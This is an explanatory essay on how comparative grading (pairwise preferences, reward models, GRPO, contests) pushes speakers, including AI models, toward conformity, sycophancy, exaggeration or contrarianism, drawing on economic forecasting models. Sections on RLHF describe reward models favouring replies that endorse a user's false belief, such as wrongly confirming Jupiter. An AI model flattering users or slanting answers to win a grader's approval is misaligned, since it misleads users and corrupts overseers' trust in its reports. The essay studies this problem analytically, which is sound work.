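# Conformity and contrarianism in AI systems graded by comparison

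## What comparative grading is and what an honest report would be

Developers of AI systems often grade an answer by comparing it with a rival system's answer, other answers from the same system, or what the judge expected to hear. This is comparative grading, as opposed to scoring against a fixed standard such as an answer key. The judge can be a human rater, a market, an audience or a reward model, which is a second model that gives answers a numerical score. Economists studied speakers graded this way long before chatbots existed, mostly with financial forecasters in mind. Their models show that grading can lead speakers to say something other than what their information supports. Depending on the grading rule and what the judge knows, speakers may shift toward the expected answer, shift away from it, or report what their information supports.

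Suppose a user asks which planet has the most known moons and adds, "I think it's Jupiter." One system answers Saturn and explains that the user's guess is wrong. Another confirms Jupiter and adds a friendly fact about Ganymede. Saturn has far more known moons, but the rater who compares the two replies has no answer key, half remembers Jupiter from an old article, and finds the second reply more pleasant to read. The rater picks the second reply, and training then treats the wrong answer as the better one.

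Reward models fairly often favor replies that endorse a user's error over replies that correct it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorse the error and 64 that correct it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The correcting replies had the higher average score on most questions, but the endorsing replies did on roughly 30 to 40 percent. Because the model was told to write both kinds of reply, this figure describes the scoring, not how often a chatbot would endorse the error without being told to.

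### Forms of grading

The simplest form of comparative grading is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) points out that the chosen answer is often not correct. It is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

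Human choices are expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict them. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores leaves every prediction the same. The scale therefore has no zero point and no score above which an answer counts as true. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. If 70 percent of raters pick Jupiter over Saturn, the best-fitting lead for Jupiter is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A reward model with that lead describes the raters accurately, whether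 or not Jupiter is the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the result close to the starting model. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

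Suppose the starting model answers the moon question with Saturn 80 percent of the time and Jupiter 20 percent. With Jupiter ahead by 0.85, Jupiter's share rises to 37 percent at β = 1 and 76 percent at β = 3. If Jupiter's share starts at 1 percent, it rises to only about 2 percent at β = 1 and 11 percent at β = 3. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, also favors whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

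Group-relative reward compares a model's answers with one another. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training signal for each is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as do scores of 103, 102, 102 and 101. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely, so the best of four bad answers is still reinforced.

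Subtracting the mean does not change which answer in the group scores highest, so if the scores come from an answer key, the correct answer still ranks first. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail, and some versions of the algorithm drop the division for that reason. If the scores instead come from a reward model trained on pairwise choices, comparison is used twice, and the second comparison favors whatever the first one favored.

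A ranking with a prize goes further and discards the size of the error. The *Wall Street Journal* has long run a survey that ranks economists by the accuracy of their forecasts, and the most accurate one typically gets a write-up. In the pure case, a winner-take-all contest, an entrant who narrowly misses first place gets the same reward as the worst entrant.

Absolute scoring, by contrast, compares an answer only with the outcome. For probabilities, the usual tool is a proper scoring rule, under which the honest report has the best expected score. The classic example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

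Take a forecaster whose evidence supports a 70 percent chance of rain:

- Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Stating 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.
- Stating 0.5 gives 0.25 as well.

In general, if the evidence supports probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the honest report minimizes the expected penalty whatever other forecasters say. But if a prize goes to whoever has the lowest penalty, the chance of winning depends on the other forecasts too, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy.

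### The honest report

Many questions call for an estimate and not a probability, and for these the economic literature has a standard benchmark. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, build their analysis on it. The truth is a number x. Before anyone sees private evidence, everyone believes that x follows a normal distribution with mean m and precision v. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a narrow spread.) The speaker then sees a signal s, which equals x plus normally distributed noise of precision t. The honest report is the speaker's best estimate given both:

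honest report = (t s + v m) / (t + v).

With m = 0, v = t = 1 and s = 2, the honest report is 1. The prior mean is 0, the speaker's signal is 2, and the two are equally reliable, so the best estimate is halfway between them. If the signal were three times as precise (t = 3), the honest report would be 1.5.

So an honest report is already closer to the prior than the raw evidence is. Honest forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict, and Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that the popular press often takes this pattern for herding, though honest forecasting produces it too. A better check is whether the forecast helps predict its own error. An honest forecast does not, because a forecaster who could predict the error would already have corrected for it.

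In this setting, the honest report also minimizes any expected symmetric penalty on the error, including squared error. A judge who commits in advance to scoring speakers by the size of their error therefore gets honest reports. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysis, dishonest reporting arises because judges don't do this.

A language model is not given the numbers m, v, t and s. Its closest equivalent to a signal is what it can learn about the question from its training data, tools and reasoning, and its closest equivalent to a prior is what people generally believe. Experimenters mostly get around this by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's opinion attached, and treating the neutral answer as a stand-in for the honest one. This stand-in is imprecise because a model may already have absorbed a popular error, in which case its neutral answer is wrong even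 without a user's influence.

### Ways to depart from it

With the prior at 0, the signal at 2 and the honest report at 1, a speaker who states 0.5 conforms, because the report is closer to the prior than the evidence warrants. A speaker who states 1.3 exaggerates, because the report is further toward the signal than the evidence warrants. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a motive for each. A forecaster who the market assumes is honest looks more competent by reporting less than 1, while an entrant in a winner-take-all contest against honest rivals gains by reporting more than 1.

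Contrarianism, which people easily confuse with exaggeration, means opposing the expected view whatever the evidence. An exaggerator who receives a signal of −2 states something below −1, but one who receives a signal of 0 states 0. A contrarian who receives a signal of 0 still finds a reason to say something startling. An audience that knows how much a speaker exaggerates can recover the signal, but it learns nothing about the signal from a speaker who would have objected anyway.

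Sycophancy is conformity to a view that the user has stated or implied. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false view, which is sensible because agreeing with a correct user is not an error. They also exclude errors that a model would have made with no opinion in the prompt. Some other researchers extend the word to flattery and emotional validation. The economists Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, call slanting toward the judge's prior "pandering" and distortion away from it "anti-pandering", which can include both exaggeration and contrarianism.

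A speaker can conform to the common prior or to the judge's private opinion, and these can pull the report in opposite directions. If the judge privately leans toward 3, a speaker who guesses this and wants to please will move up from 1, away from the prior. This looks like exaggeration relative to the prior, but the speaker is conforming to the judge's opinion. Ottaviani and Sørensen make this distinction between their own model and the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 "yes-men" model, in which a worker slants a report toward what the boss has probably seen.

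Other speakers' answers are a third target of conformity. Conformity to them is the hardest kind to identify from outside because those answers are often good evidence. Suppose a second forecaster with an independent and equally precise signal honestly reports 0. The best estimate from both signals and the prior is (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. A speaker who hears the second forecaster and moves from 1 to 0.67 is responding correctly to evidence, and only a move below 0.67 is conformity. The same applies to the judge's opinion whenever it rests on the judge's own evidence.

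These targets are often hard to tell apart when people grade chatbots. A rater may prefer the Jupiter reply because it supports the user, or because the rater also believes in Jupiter. When the prompt's writer also grades the replies, the two explanations coincide. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having someone else grade the replies. This seems plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

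### Incentives without intentions

The economic models describe people who think about their reputations and choose their words accordingly, but they can also apply to a language model that does neither. Hörner and Onuchic, whose main application is the comparison of chatbots, assume systems that are neither hostile to the user nor deliberately deceptive, and that earn a reward when the judge selects them. The economic models can apply to such systems because training selects among reports, reinforcing those that score well and making those that score badly rare.

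This idea has a formal basis older than language models. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied players who do no strategic reasoning and merely repeat what has paid off. In a continuous-time limit their behavior follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

rate of change of q = q × (r − average r),

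where q is the share of a behavior and r is its reward. Behavior that earns more than the average spreads, and behavior that earns less dies out. If the process settles at a stable point, no available behavior would do better there, which is what game theorists mean by an equilibrium. To say that a grading rule gives a trained model an "incentive" to conform is then to say that, among the answers the model actually produces, the conforming ones score above average.

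None of this requires the model to want a high score. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the agent need not come to value reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general claim that any pattern of computation inside a model gains influence to the extent that it leads to behavior that training selects. A habit of agreeing, a habit of sounding sure and a deliberate plan to please the rater can all gain influence this way.

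The analogy has limits, and some of them bear directly on what the economic models can predict:

- **The mathematics is only approximate.** Ordinary gradient training does not follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the difference for a mixture of policies: an above-average component still gains, but the push on it is proportional to its current share. An answer that the model gives 1 percent of the time therefore gets a hundredth of the push that the replicator equation implies. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls the equation an "idealized simplification" for the same reason. Börgers and Sarin themselves found that their match between learning and evolution holds only under certain conditions.
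- **Training does not find every profitable behavior.** A human forecaster can work out a clever distortion without ever having tried it. A model that never produces the distortion during training never gets a reward for it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that habits from pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text, persist through later training, and that developers stop well short of the optimum. An economic model is thus better at giving the direction of a drift than its size.
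- **The judge may not adapt.** In an economic equilibrium the judge knows the speakers' incentives and discounts their reports accordingly. A reward model that stays fixed during training cannot do this. It is closer to Ottaviani and Sørensen's naive market, which takes every forecast at face value, so their results for that case probably carry over better than their results for a fully rational audience.

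The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits the effects of an AI's own reflection, and emphasizes that identical behavior in training can lead to very different behavior in use. In the moon question, for example, a habit of agreeing with the user and a habit of repeating popular beliefs both produce "Jupiter" and earn the rater's vote. The two habits lead to different answers only when a user has a false belief that hardly anyone shares.

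## Theory: grades based on how competent the speaker seems

Employers, investors and readers rarely score a forecaster by formula. They decide whether to pay, promote or listen to a forecaster based on their impression of how good the forecaster is. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this gives forecasters a reason to misreport, even though an honest report is the most accurate one they can give. This happens because the judge wants to know how good the forecaster's private information is, but an honest report also contains the prior, which everyone already had.

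### The reputational model

The model has four steps:

1. The speaker sees a signal. Talented speakers get more precise signals, but neither the speaker nor the judge knows how talented this speaker is.
2. The speaker states a report.
3. The truth comes out, and the judge sees it.
4. The judge works back from the report to the signal that must have produced it, and compares that signal with the truth. The closer the two are, the higher the judge rates the speaker's talent.

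The speaker cares only about the rating. Economists call the speaker's report "cheap talk" because it affects the speaker only through what the judge concludes from it.

In the running example, the prior is 0, the signal 2 and the honest report 1. Honest speakers report half their signal, so a judge who assumes the speaker is honest doubles the report to infer the signal. If the speaker honestly says 1, the judge infers a signal of 2. But the speaker's best estimate of the truth is 1, so it expects the judge to find that its signal was off by about 1. If it says 0.5 instead, the judge infers a signal of 1, which matches the speaker's best estimate.

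In general, a speaker whom the judge takes at face value does best with

shaded report = (t/(t + v))² s + [1 − (t/(t + v))²] m.

The honest report puts weight t/(t + v) on the signal. The square appears because the speaker discounts twice, once to reach its honest estimate and again because it presents that estimate as if it were the raw signal.

The gain is easy to compute if the judge measures closeness by squared distance. Given a signal of 2, the truth has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The expected squared distance between the inferred signal and the truth is 1.5 after an honest report and 0.5 after the shaded one. It returns to 1.5 if the speaker says 0, so shading helps only up to a point. Shading makes the speaker look better informed, but it also makes the report less accurate, raising its expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.75.

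The motive to shade disappears if the signal is perfect or there is no prior information. If the signal is three times as precise as the prior, the honest report is 1.5 and the shaded one is 1.125. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a handbook chapter on this literature, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) attribute the conflict to the use of public information. The judge tries to remove it from the report to see what the speaker knew privately, while the speaker wants to keep it in because it helps predict the truth.

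Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the speaker does best to report its honest estimate if the judge is more naive, mistaking the report for the raw signal and doing no doubling. The speaker shades its report when the judge knows that honest speakers blend in the prior but assumes they make no other adjustment.

### Once the judge understands

Suppose the judge learns that speakers shade their reports and starts multiplying them by four. A report of 0.5 now leads the judge back to a signal of 2, so the speaker must report 0.25 to get credit for a signal of 1. If the judge adjusts again, the speaker moves to 0.125, and so on toward 0, where reports carry no information. No point along the way is stable, because whenever the judge can recover the signal exactly, the speaker would rather have the judge infer a different one.

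What can survive is a vaguer kind of report. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an equilibrium in which the speaker says only "high" or "low", depending on whether the signal is above or below the prior mean. The judge translates the two words into the best estimates they support:

m ± √(2t / (π v (v + t))).

With m = 0 and v = t = 1, this is about +0.56 for "high" and −0.56 for "low". A speaker with a signal of 2 thinks there is a 92 percent chance that the truth is above 0, so it says "high". A speaker with a signal of 0.1 thinks the chance is only 53 percent, but it still does better with "high" than with "low". Neither gains by switching, and neither can tell the judge how strong its signal was. In another equilibrium, speakers say the same thing whatever they saw and the judge ignores them.

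Coarse reports are not biased toward or away from the prior on average. The speaker with a signal of 2 has an honest estimate of 1, and the speaker with a signal of 0.1 has an honest estimate of 0.05, but the judge interprets both reports as 0.56. The first speaker looks like a conformist and the second like an exaggerator, and across all signals the two errors cancel. The usual check, whether a report helps to predict its own error, would therefore miss coarseness. It would detect shading, because shaded reports are predictably too close to the prior. A researcher would need to see the speaker's private information to detect coarseness.

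Coarse reports still lose information. In the example, someone who knows only the prior has an expected squared error of 1. Honest reports would reduce it to 0.5, but the two-word equilibrium reduces it only to 0.68. Shaded reports taken at face value reduce it to 0.625, so in this case a gullible judge gets better estimates than a shrewd one. Marinovic and colleagues recall that *The Economist* once found a group of London garbagemen, who presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect, surprisingly good at forecasting economic variables.

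The result does not depend much on the bell curves. A companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), proves that when signals vary continuously, full honesty fails for almost any combination of prior and reward for reputation. There are two exceptions. Honesty still holds if the signal is always either perfect or pure noise, since a report that differs from the signal then has no chance of being exactly right. It also holds if the prior favors no answer over any other.

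Speakers have more room to be honest when a question has only two answers, but only if opinion is fairly evenly divided. Suppose the moon question is between Jupiter and Saturn, everyone starts out 80 percent sure of Jupiter, and a typical speaker's private evidence points to the right planet 70 percent of the time. A speaker whose evidence points to Saturn is still 63 percent sure of Jupiter. The judge will later learn the answer and think better of those who got it right, so this speaker says Jupiter. A speaker whose evidence points to Jupiter is 90 percent sure and says the same thing. Saying Jupiter is not dishonest in itself, since it is the likelier answer in both cases, but the listener can't tell whether the speaker is 63 or 90 percent sure. With evidence this good, the two speakers can credibly give different answers only if everyone starts out between 30 and 70 percent sure of Jupiter.

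Shading can persist under a judge who fully understands it if the speaker also cares about accuracy. Suppose the speaker minimizes the squared error of its report plus one tenth of the squared distance between the signal the judge infers and the truth. In one equilibrium, it reports about 0.36 times its signal. With a signal of 2 it says 0.72, and the judge correctly infers the 2. The speaker would do worse by reporting its honest estimate of 1, because the judge would infer a signal near 2.8. If the weight on seeming competent rises above one eighth, this equilibrium disappears. Marinovic and colleagues find a similar breakdown in a model that combines reputation with a prize for accuracy. Once the concern for reputation is strong enough, speakers can no longer convey their exact signals.

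### Leaning toward the judge's own opinion

So far the judge has always eventually learned the truth. In many jobs nobody does, and the judge has little to go on except their own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this situation. A boss needs an estimate of some number and has a rough private estimate of it. A worker can get a better signal by working harder. If no further information about the number will ever arrive, the boss has to pay the worker according to how close the worker's answer comes to the boss's own estimate, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains in a summary of the model.

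This can work reasonably well because both people are estimating the same number, so a diligent worker will on average land closer to the boss than a lazy one. Problems start when the worker learns what the boss thinks. In the running example, a worker with a signal of 2 and no hint expects the boss's estimate to be 1, which is also the honest report. If the boss then mentions a private estimate of 3, based on evidence as good as the worker's, the honest report rises to (2 + 3 + 0)/3, or about 1.67, but the pay rule rewards saying 3. A vague hint has a weaker effect in the same direction. If the worker overhears a hint of 3, which is the boss's estimate plus noise with a variance of 1, the honest report is 1.4 and the best-paid one is 2.2.

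A speaker rewarded for being close to the judge's opinion will therefore give its best guess of that opinion. This guess is also the speaker's honest answer as long as the speaker cannot predict the judge's mistakes. It can predict them when a user writes "I think it's Jupiter", or when most raters share a misconception, even if the prompt contains no opinion.

In Prendergast's model, the boss tolerates some flattery because the pay rule that encourages it also makes the worker work. A flat wage would remove the reason to flatter, but also the reason to look for good evidence, though Prendergast shows that firms may still do better without incentive pay. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose, showing that a suitably designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports. This suggests that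 yes-men are a product of a particular way of paying workers more than an unavoidable result of subjective grading. The solution doesn't carry over to cases where a judge just picks the answer they like better, because nobody has designed a contract there.

Promotions can have the same effect as pay. In Nyman and Cummins' *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees compete for promotion by making investment decisions. They agree too much with their supervisor when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterward.

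A judge who never learns the truth can also push speakers toward the common prior, even if the judge has no private opinion to flatter. Marinovic and colleagues note that speakers who care only about their reputation would then always report the prior. A judge who infers a signal of 2 has to assume that about half of it is noise, but has no such reason to doubt a signal of 0. In the example, the report falls from 1 to 0. Speakers shade their reports less when the judge sees the outcome, because they then want their apparent signal to be near the truth, which is probably not 0.

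### Copying earlier speakers

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, study managers who decide one after another whether to invest. Some managers are smart and some are not, but nobody knows which, not even the managers themselves. Employers in the labor market see the decisions and the resulting profits and update their view of each manager. The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to see the same thing, while the others see unrelated noise.

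Some numbers help here. Say that half of all managers are smart, that smart managers all receive the same signal, and that this signal is right 80 percent of the time. The rest might as well flip coins. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand. Manager A invests, which reveals a good signal. Manager B has a bad signal, and so considers success and failure equally likely. If the market expects honest decisions, B can expect the following ratings, given as the probability that B is smart:

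| B's decision | B turns out right | B turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Contradicts A | 53% | 13% | 33% |

Two smart managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one is not smart. B therefore does better to follow A and suppress the bad signal. Being wrong is much less damaging to B if A is wrong too, because the market can attribute a shared mistake to a misleading signal that also fooled smart people.

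Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding of this kind needs correlated signals. Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen's reply, *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose the signals are independent, each is right 70 percent of the time, and the starting chance of success is 60 percent. When A invests, the chance rises to 78 percent, and B's bad signal brings it back down to 60. Success is still more likely than failure, so B has the best chance of looking right by investing. B is indifferent only when the starting chance is exactly 50 percent, and in that case correlation is needed to make B herd. With a long enough sequence of managers, reputational herding is certain to begin, whatever the starting chance.

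B's investment can be a good decision. If success earns as much as failure loses, the owner of the money would also want to invest at a 60 percent chance of success. People who invest their own money copy their predecessors for this reason in models of what economists call statistical herding. But if success earns 1 and failure loses 2, investing at 60 percent loses 0.2 on average, and the owner would want to stay out. B still invests, because B's reputation depends on which outcome is more likely, not on how much money is at stake.

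### Speakers who know how good they are

In these models speakers conform partly because they don't know their own talent. Brett Trueman, in 1994, first analyzed forecasters who do know it, and for them the incentive can reverse. Good information justifies moving further from the prior than poor information does. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and the signal has precision 4 for an able speaker and 1/4 for a less able one, then their honest estimates have standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.45, respectively. An estimate of 1.5 is then about 34 times as likely to come from the able speaker as from the less able one, while an estimate of 0 is only half as likely to. Since a bold report is a sign of ability, each speaker has a reason to make its report a little bolder than its honest estimate.

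Whether speakers exaggerate or lean toward the prior depends on what the judge believes they are reporting. In the companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that speakers who know their ability exaggerate if the judge expects honest estimates, but still lean toward the prior if the judge expects raw signals. More able speakers' honest estimates tend to land further from the prior, but among raw signals it is the less able speakers' that do, because they are noisier. An extreme raw signal therefore looks like a mistake. Marinovic and colleagues add that speakers tend to exaggerate when the prior is tight, and to lean toward it when the truth is very uncertain beforehand, because a bold report is then weak evidence of ability.

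In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Lars Stole, managers know how precise their own information is, but the market sees only their decisions, not the outcomes. The market judges managers by how bold their decisions are, so managers act more boldly than their information justifies. Unlike cheap talk, a decision has consequences the manager cares about, which limits the exaggeration and lets the market infer the manager's information. When managers decide repeatedly, the model predicts that newcomers will be too bold and veterans too reluctant to change course, since a veteran who does so reveals that they were poorly informed before. Other economists have predicted the opposite, arguing that newcomers know too little about their own ability to take the risk.

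Gilat Levy's 2004 model belongs to the same family, although in it the correct answer is revealed. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, class it among models of "anti-herding", in which experts go against a popular belief to improve their reputation. The moon question can show why experts might do this. Again everyone starts out 80 percent sure of Jupiter. An able speaker's evidence is right 90 percent of the time and a less able speaker's 60 percent, and each speaker knows its own type. If the evidence points to Saturn, the able speaker is only 31 percent sure of Jupiter and says Saturn. The less able speaker is still 73 percent sure of Jupiter and, if honest, says Jupiter. Only able speakers would then say Saturn, so that answer would show that a speaker is able even if it turned out to be wrong.

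Less able speakers also seek that advantage. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium for this kind of case, a less able speaker with contrary evidence sometimes gives the unpopular answer even though it thinks the popular one is more likely to be right. This is exaggeration rather than contrarianism, because speakers whose evidence supports the popular answer still give it. Knowing one's own ability does not always lead to boldness. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez list exceptions, including a 2006 model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in which experts know their type and still follow the prior.

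### Being the only able speaker

A speaker may also want its rivals to look bad. In 2001, Florian Effinger and Mattias Polborn added this motive to a model of two experts who speak in turn without knowing their own ability. In their model, an expert is worth more if the other turns out to be incompetent. Agreement makes it hard to stand out, so the later speaker has a reason to oppose the earlier one if being the only able expert is valuable enough.

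In the herding example, whether manager B copies A, acts honestly or contradicts A depends on the reward for being the only smart manager. A manager earns 1 if both managers are smart and K if only that manager is. When K is below about 2.5, B follows A even with a contrary signal. Between 2.5 and about 10.7, B does best to act on its own signal. Above 10.7, B contradicts A even when both have the same signal, which is contrarianism in the strict sense. These figures assume that the market expects honest decisions. A market that understood B's motive would discount B's opposition.

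Caring about relative standing does not by itself have this effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that each expert behaves just as it would with no rival if the experts speak simultaneously, their signals are independent given the truth, and the truth always becomes known. An expert's report can change the judge's view of that expert's ability but not, on average, the judge's view of the other expert.

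Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez change two of the conditions: one expert starts with a better reputation, and the judge often fails to learn the truth. When that happens, the judge has to check the experts against each other. Suppose the stronger expert has a 90 percent chance of being "wise", meaning always right, and the weaker one has a 50 percent chance. Experts who are not wise are right 60 percent of the time. If the two agree and the judge takes them to be honest, their ratings rise to 93 and 62 percent. If they disagree, the judge mostly blames the weaker expert, and the ratings fall to 80 and 9 percent.

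If each expert's payoff is its share of the two experts' combined ratings, a stronger expert who is not wise gains by contradicting its own signal, because this raises the chance of a disagreement from 44 to 56 percent. The weaker expert cannot do the same and reports honestly. Better signals can make this problem worse, because they help the stronger expert predict what the rival will say. The incentive disappears if the experts start with equal reputations, if the judge rates each of them separately, or if the judge learns the truth often enough.

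### Assumptions and predictions

The table shows the direction each set of assumptions predicts and, where there is one, the report in the running example. In that example, the honest report is 1, or 1.67 after the judge has revealed an estimate of 3.

| Assumption | Predicted direction | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge commits to scoring the report's error | Honest | 1 |
| Judge sees the outcome and takes reports as honest; speaker doesn't know its ability | Conformity to the prior | 0.5 |
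| The same, but the judge understands the speaker's motive | Coarse, with no average slant | "high" (0.56) |
| Judge never sees the outcome and has no private opinion; speaker doesn't know its ability | Complete conformity to the prior | 0 |
| Judge never sees the outcome and rewards closeness to an opinion the speaker knows | Conformity to the judge's opinion | 3 |
| Speaker has heard an earlier speaker and wants to look able | Conformity to the earlier speaker | – |
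| Speaker knows its ability; judge expects honest estimates | Exaggeration | above 1 |
| Speaker gains a great deal from being the only able one | Contrarianism toward the earlier speaker | – |
| Judge compares a strong speaker with a weak one and rarely sees the outcome | The strong speaker contradicts its own evidence | – |

A human rater who never learns the true answer best fits the yes-men row, in which the judge rewards closeness to their own opinion. The rater has little else to check an answer against, and a prompt that contains the user's guess often reveals that opinion. Without such a hint, the system's best available target is whatever raters commonly believe, so the theory predicts close to complete conformity to the prior. The well-known shading from 1 to 0.5 does not apply directly, because it requires a judge who eventually learns the true answer. Exaggeration is the most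 serious rival prediction, because Prendergast and Stole's version of it does not require the judge to learn the true answer either. It would apply if raters took a bold answer as a sign of a well-informed system, and training could then reinforce boldness whether or not the system was well informed.

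## Theory: contests that reward the most accurate speaker

A leaderboard grades entrants by a scoring rule announced in advance rather than by a judge's impressions. Once the outcomes are known, the organizer gives the prize to whoever came closest. Even with this rule, entrants who want to win in Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model submit reports that are further from the prior than their honest estimates.

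Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that rankings exist because people find it easier to remember who came first. A perfectly attentive public would not need forecasting contests, since it could look up the size of every forecaster's errors.

### The contest model

The entrants share a prior, receive equally precise signals and submit their forecasts at the same time. The forecast closest to the truth wins. With a very large number of entrants, somebody is always almost exactly right, so an entrant has to be almost exactly right too, and then splits the prize with everyone who made the same forecast. For an entrant with signal s, the expected payoff from forecasting c is therefore

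payoff = q(c | s) / g(c | c),

where q(c | s) is how likely the entrant thinks it is that the truth is c, and g(c | c) is the density of entrants who forecast c when the truth is in fact c.

In the running example, the prior is 0, the signal is 2 and the honest report is 1. If all the rivals are honest, they report half their signals, so their forecasts cluster around half the truth. If the truth is 1, many of them land near it, but if the truth is 2, they center on 1 and few reach 2.

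An entrant with a signal of 2 thinks the truth is most likely to be near 1. A bell curve is flat at its peak, so reporting a number slightly above 1 barely reduces the chance of being right. Going from 1 to 1.1 lowers that chance by 1 percent, but it lowers the number of rivals who would share the prize by 10 percent. Each further step reduces accuracy by more, until at 2 another step would lose as much as it gains. The best reply to honest rivals is therefore to report the raw signal, which raises the expected prize by about 65 percent compared with reporting 1.

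This can't be what everyone does, though. If all the rivals report their raw signals, their forecasts center on the truth wherever it is, and no outcome is less crowded than another. An entrant then does best with the honest report of 1. In equilibrium, entrants put a weight C on the signal that lies between these two extremes and satisfies (1 − C)t = C²v, which gives

C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / (2v).

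With t = v = 1, C is about 0.62, compared with an honest weight of 0.5, so the entrant reports about 1.24.

The distortion is proportionally larger when entrants know less. If the signal is three times as precise as the prior, the weight on the signal is 0.79 instead of 0.75, and a signal of 2 produces a report of 1.58 instead of 1.5. If the signal is a third as precise as the prior, the weight is 0.43 instead of 0.25, and a signal of 2 produces a report of 0.87 instead of 0.5. With signals that poor, an entrant facing honest rivals could always gain by making the forecast more extreme, however extreme it already was.

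This is exaggeration rather than contrarianism, because an entrant with a signal of 0 still reports 0. The distortion disappears if there is no shared prior, because honest forecasts then equal the raw signals and no outcome is more crowded than another.

It reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Across all signals, the expected squared error in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. Concern for reputation reduces accuracy much more, whether through shading or two-word reports.

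Smaller contests can create a stronger temptation to misreport. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the honest forecasts all lie close to 0 but the outcome usually lands far away on one side or the other. An honest forecaster wins about a third of the time, but one who reports a value just beyond the others on one side is closest to nearly every outcome on that side, and so wins almost half the time. The paper describes the same problem in machine-learning leaderboards whenever the labels are noisy.

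### Contests in probabilities

Many contests ask for probabilities and rank the entrants by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyzes two forecasters who care about both their own score and beating each other. It finds that competitive forecasters typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

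*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest between two forecasters. The first thinks an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the second thinks 90 percent. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which it considers 20 percent likely. If it reports 91 percent instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it considers 80 percent likely. Overstating adds only 0.012 to its expected Brier penalty, so it should overstate if winning is worth more to it than about 0.02 points of Brier score.

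Even forecasters without good information face this pressure. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out the equilibrium for a single event when one forecaster knows the true probability and the other knows nothing. If the true chance of rain is 80 percent, the informed forecaster declares rain certain in equilibrium, and the uninformed one picks "certain" or "impossible" at random. The uninformed forecaster then wins 35 percent of the time. An honest forecast of 50 percent would win only when the informed forecaster is wrong, 20 percent of the time.

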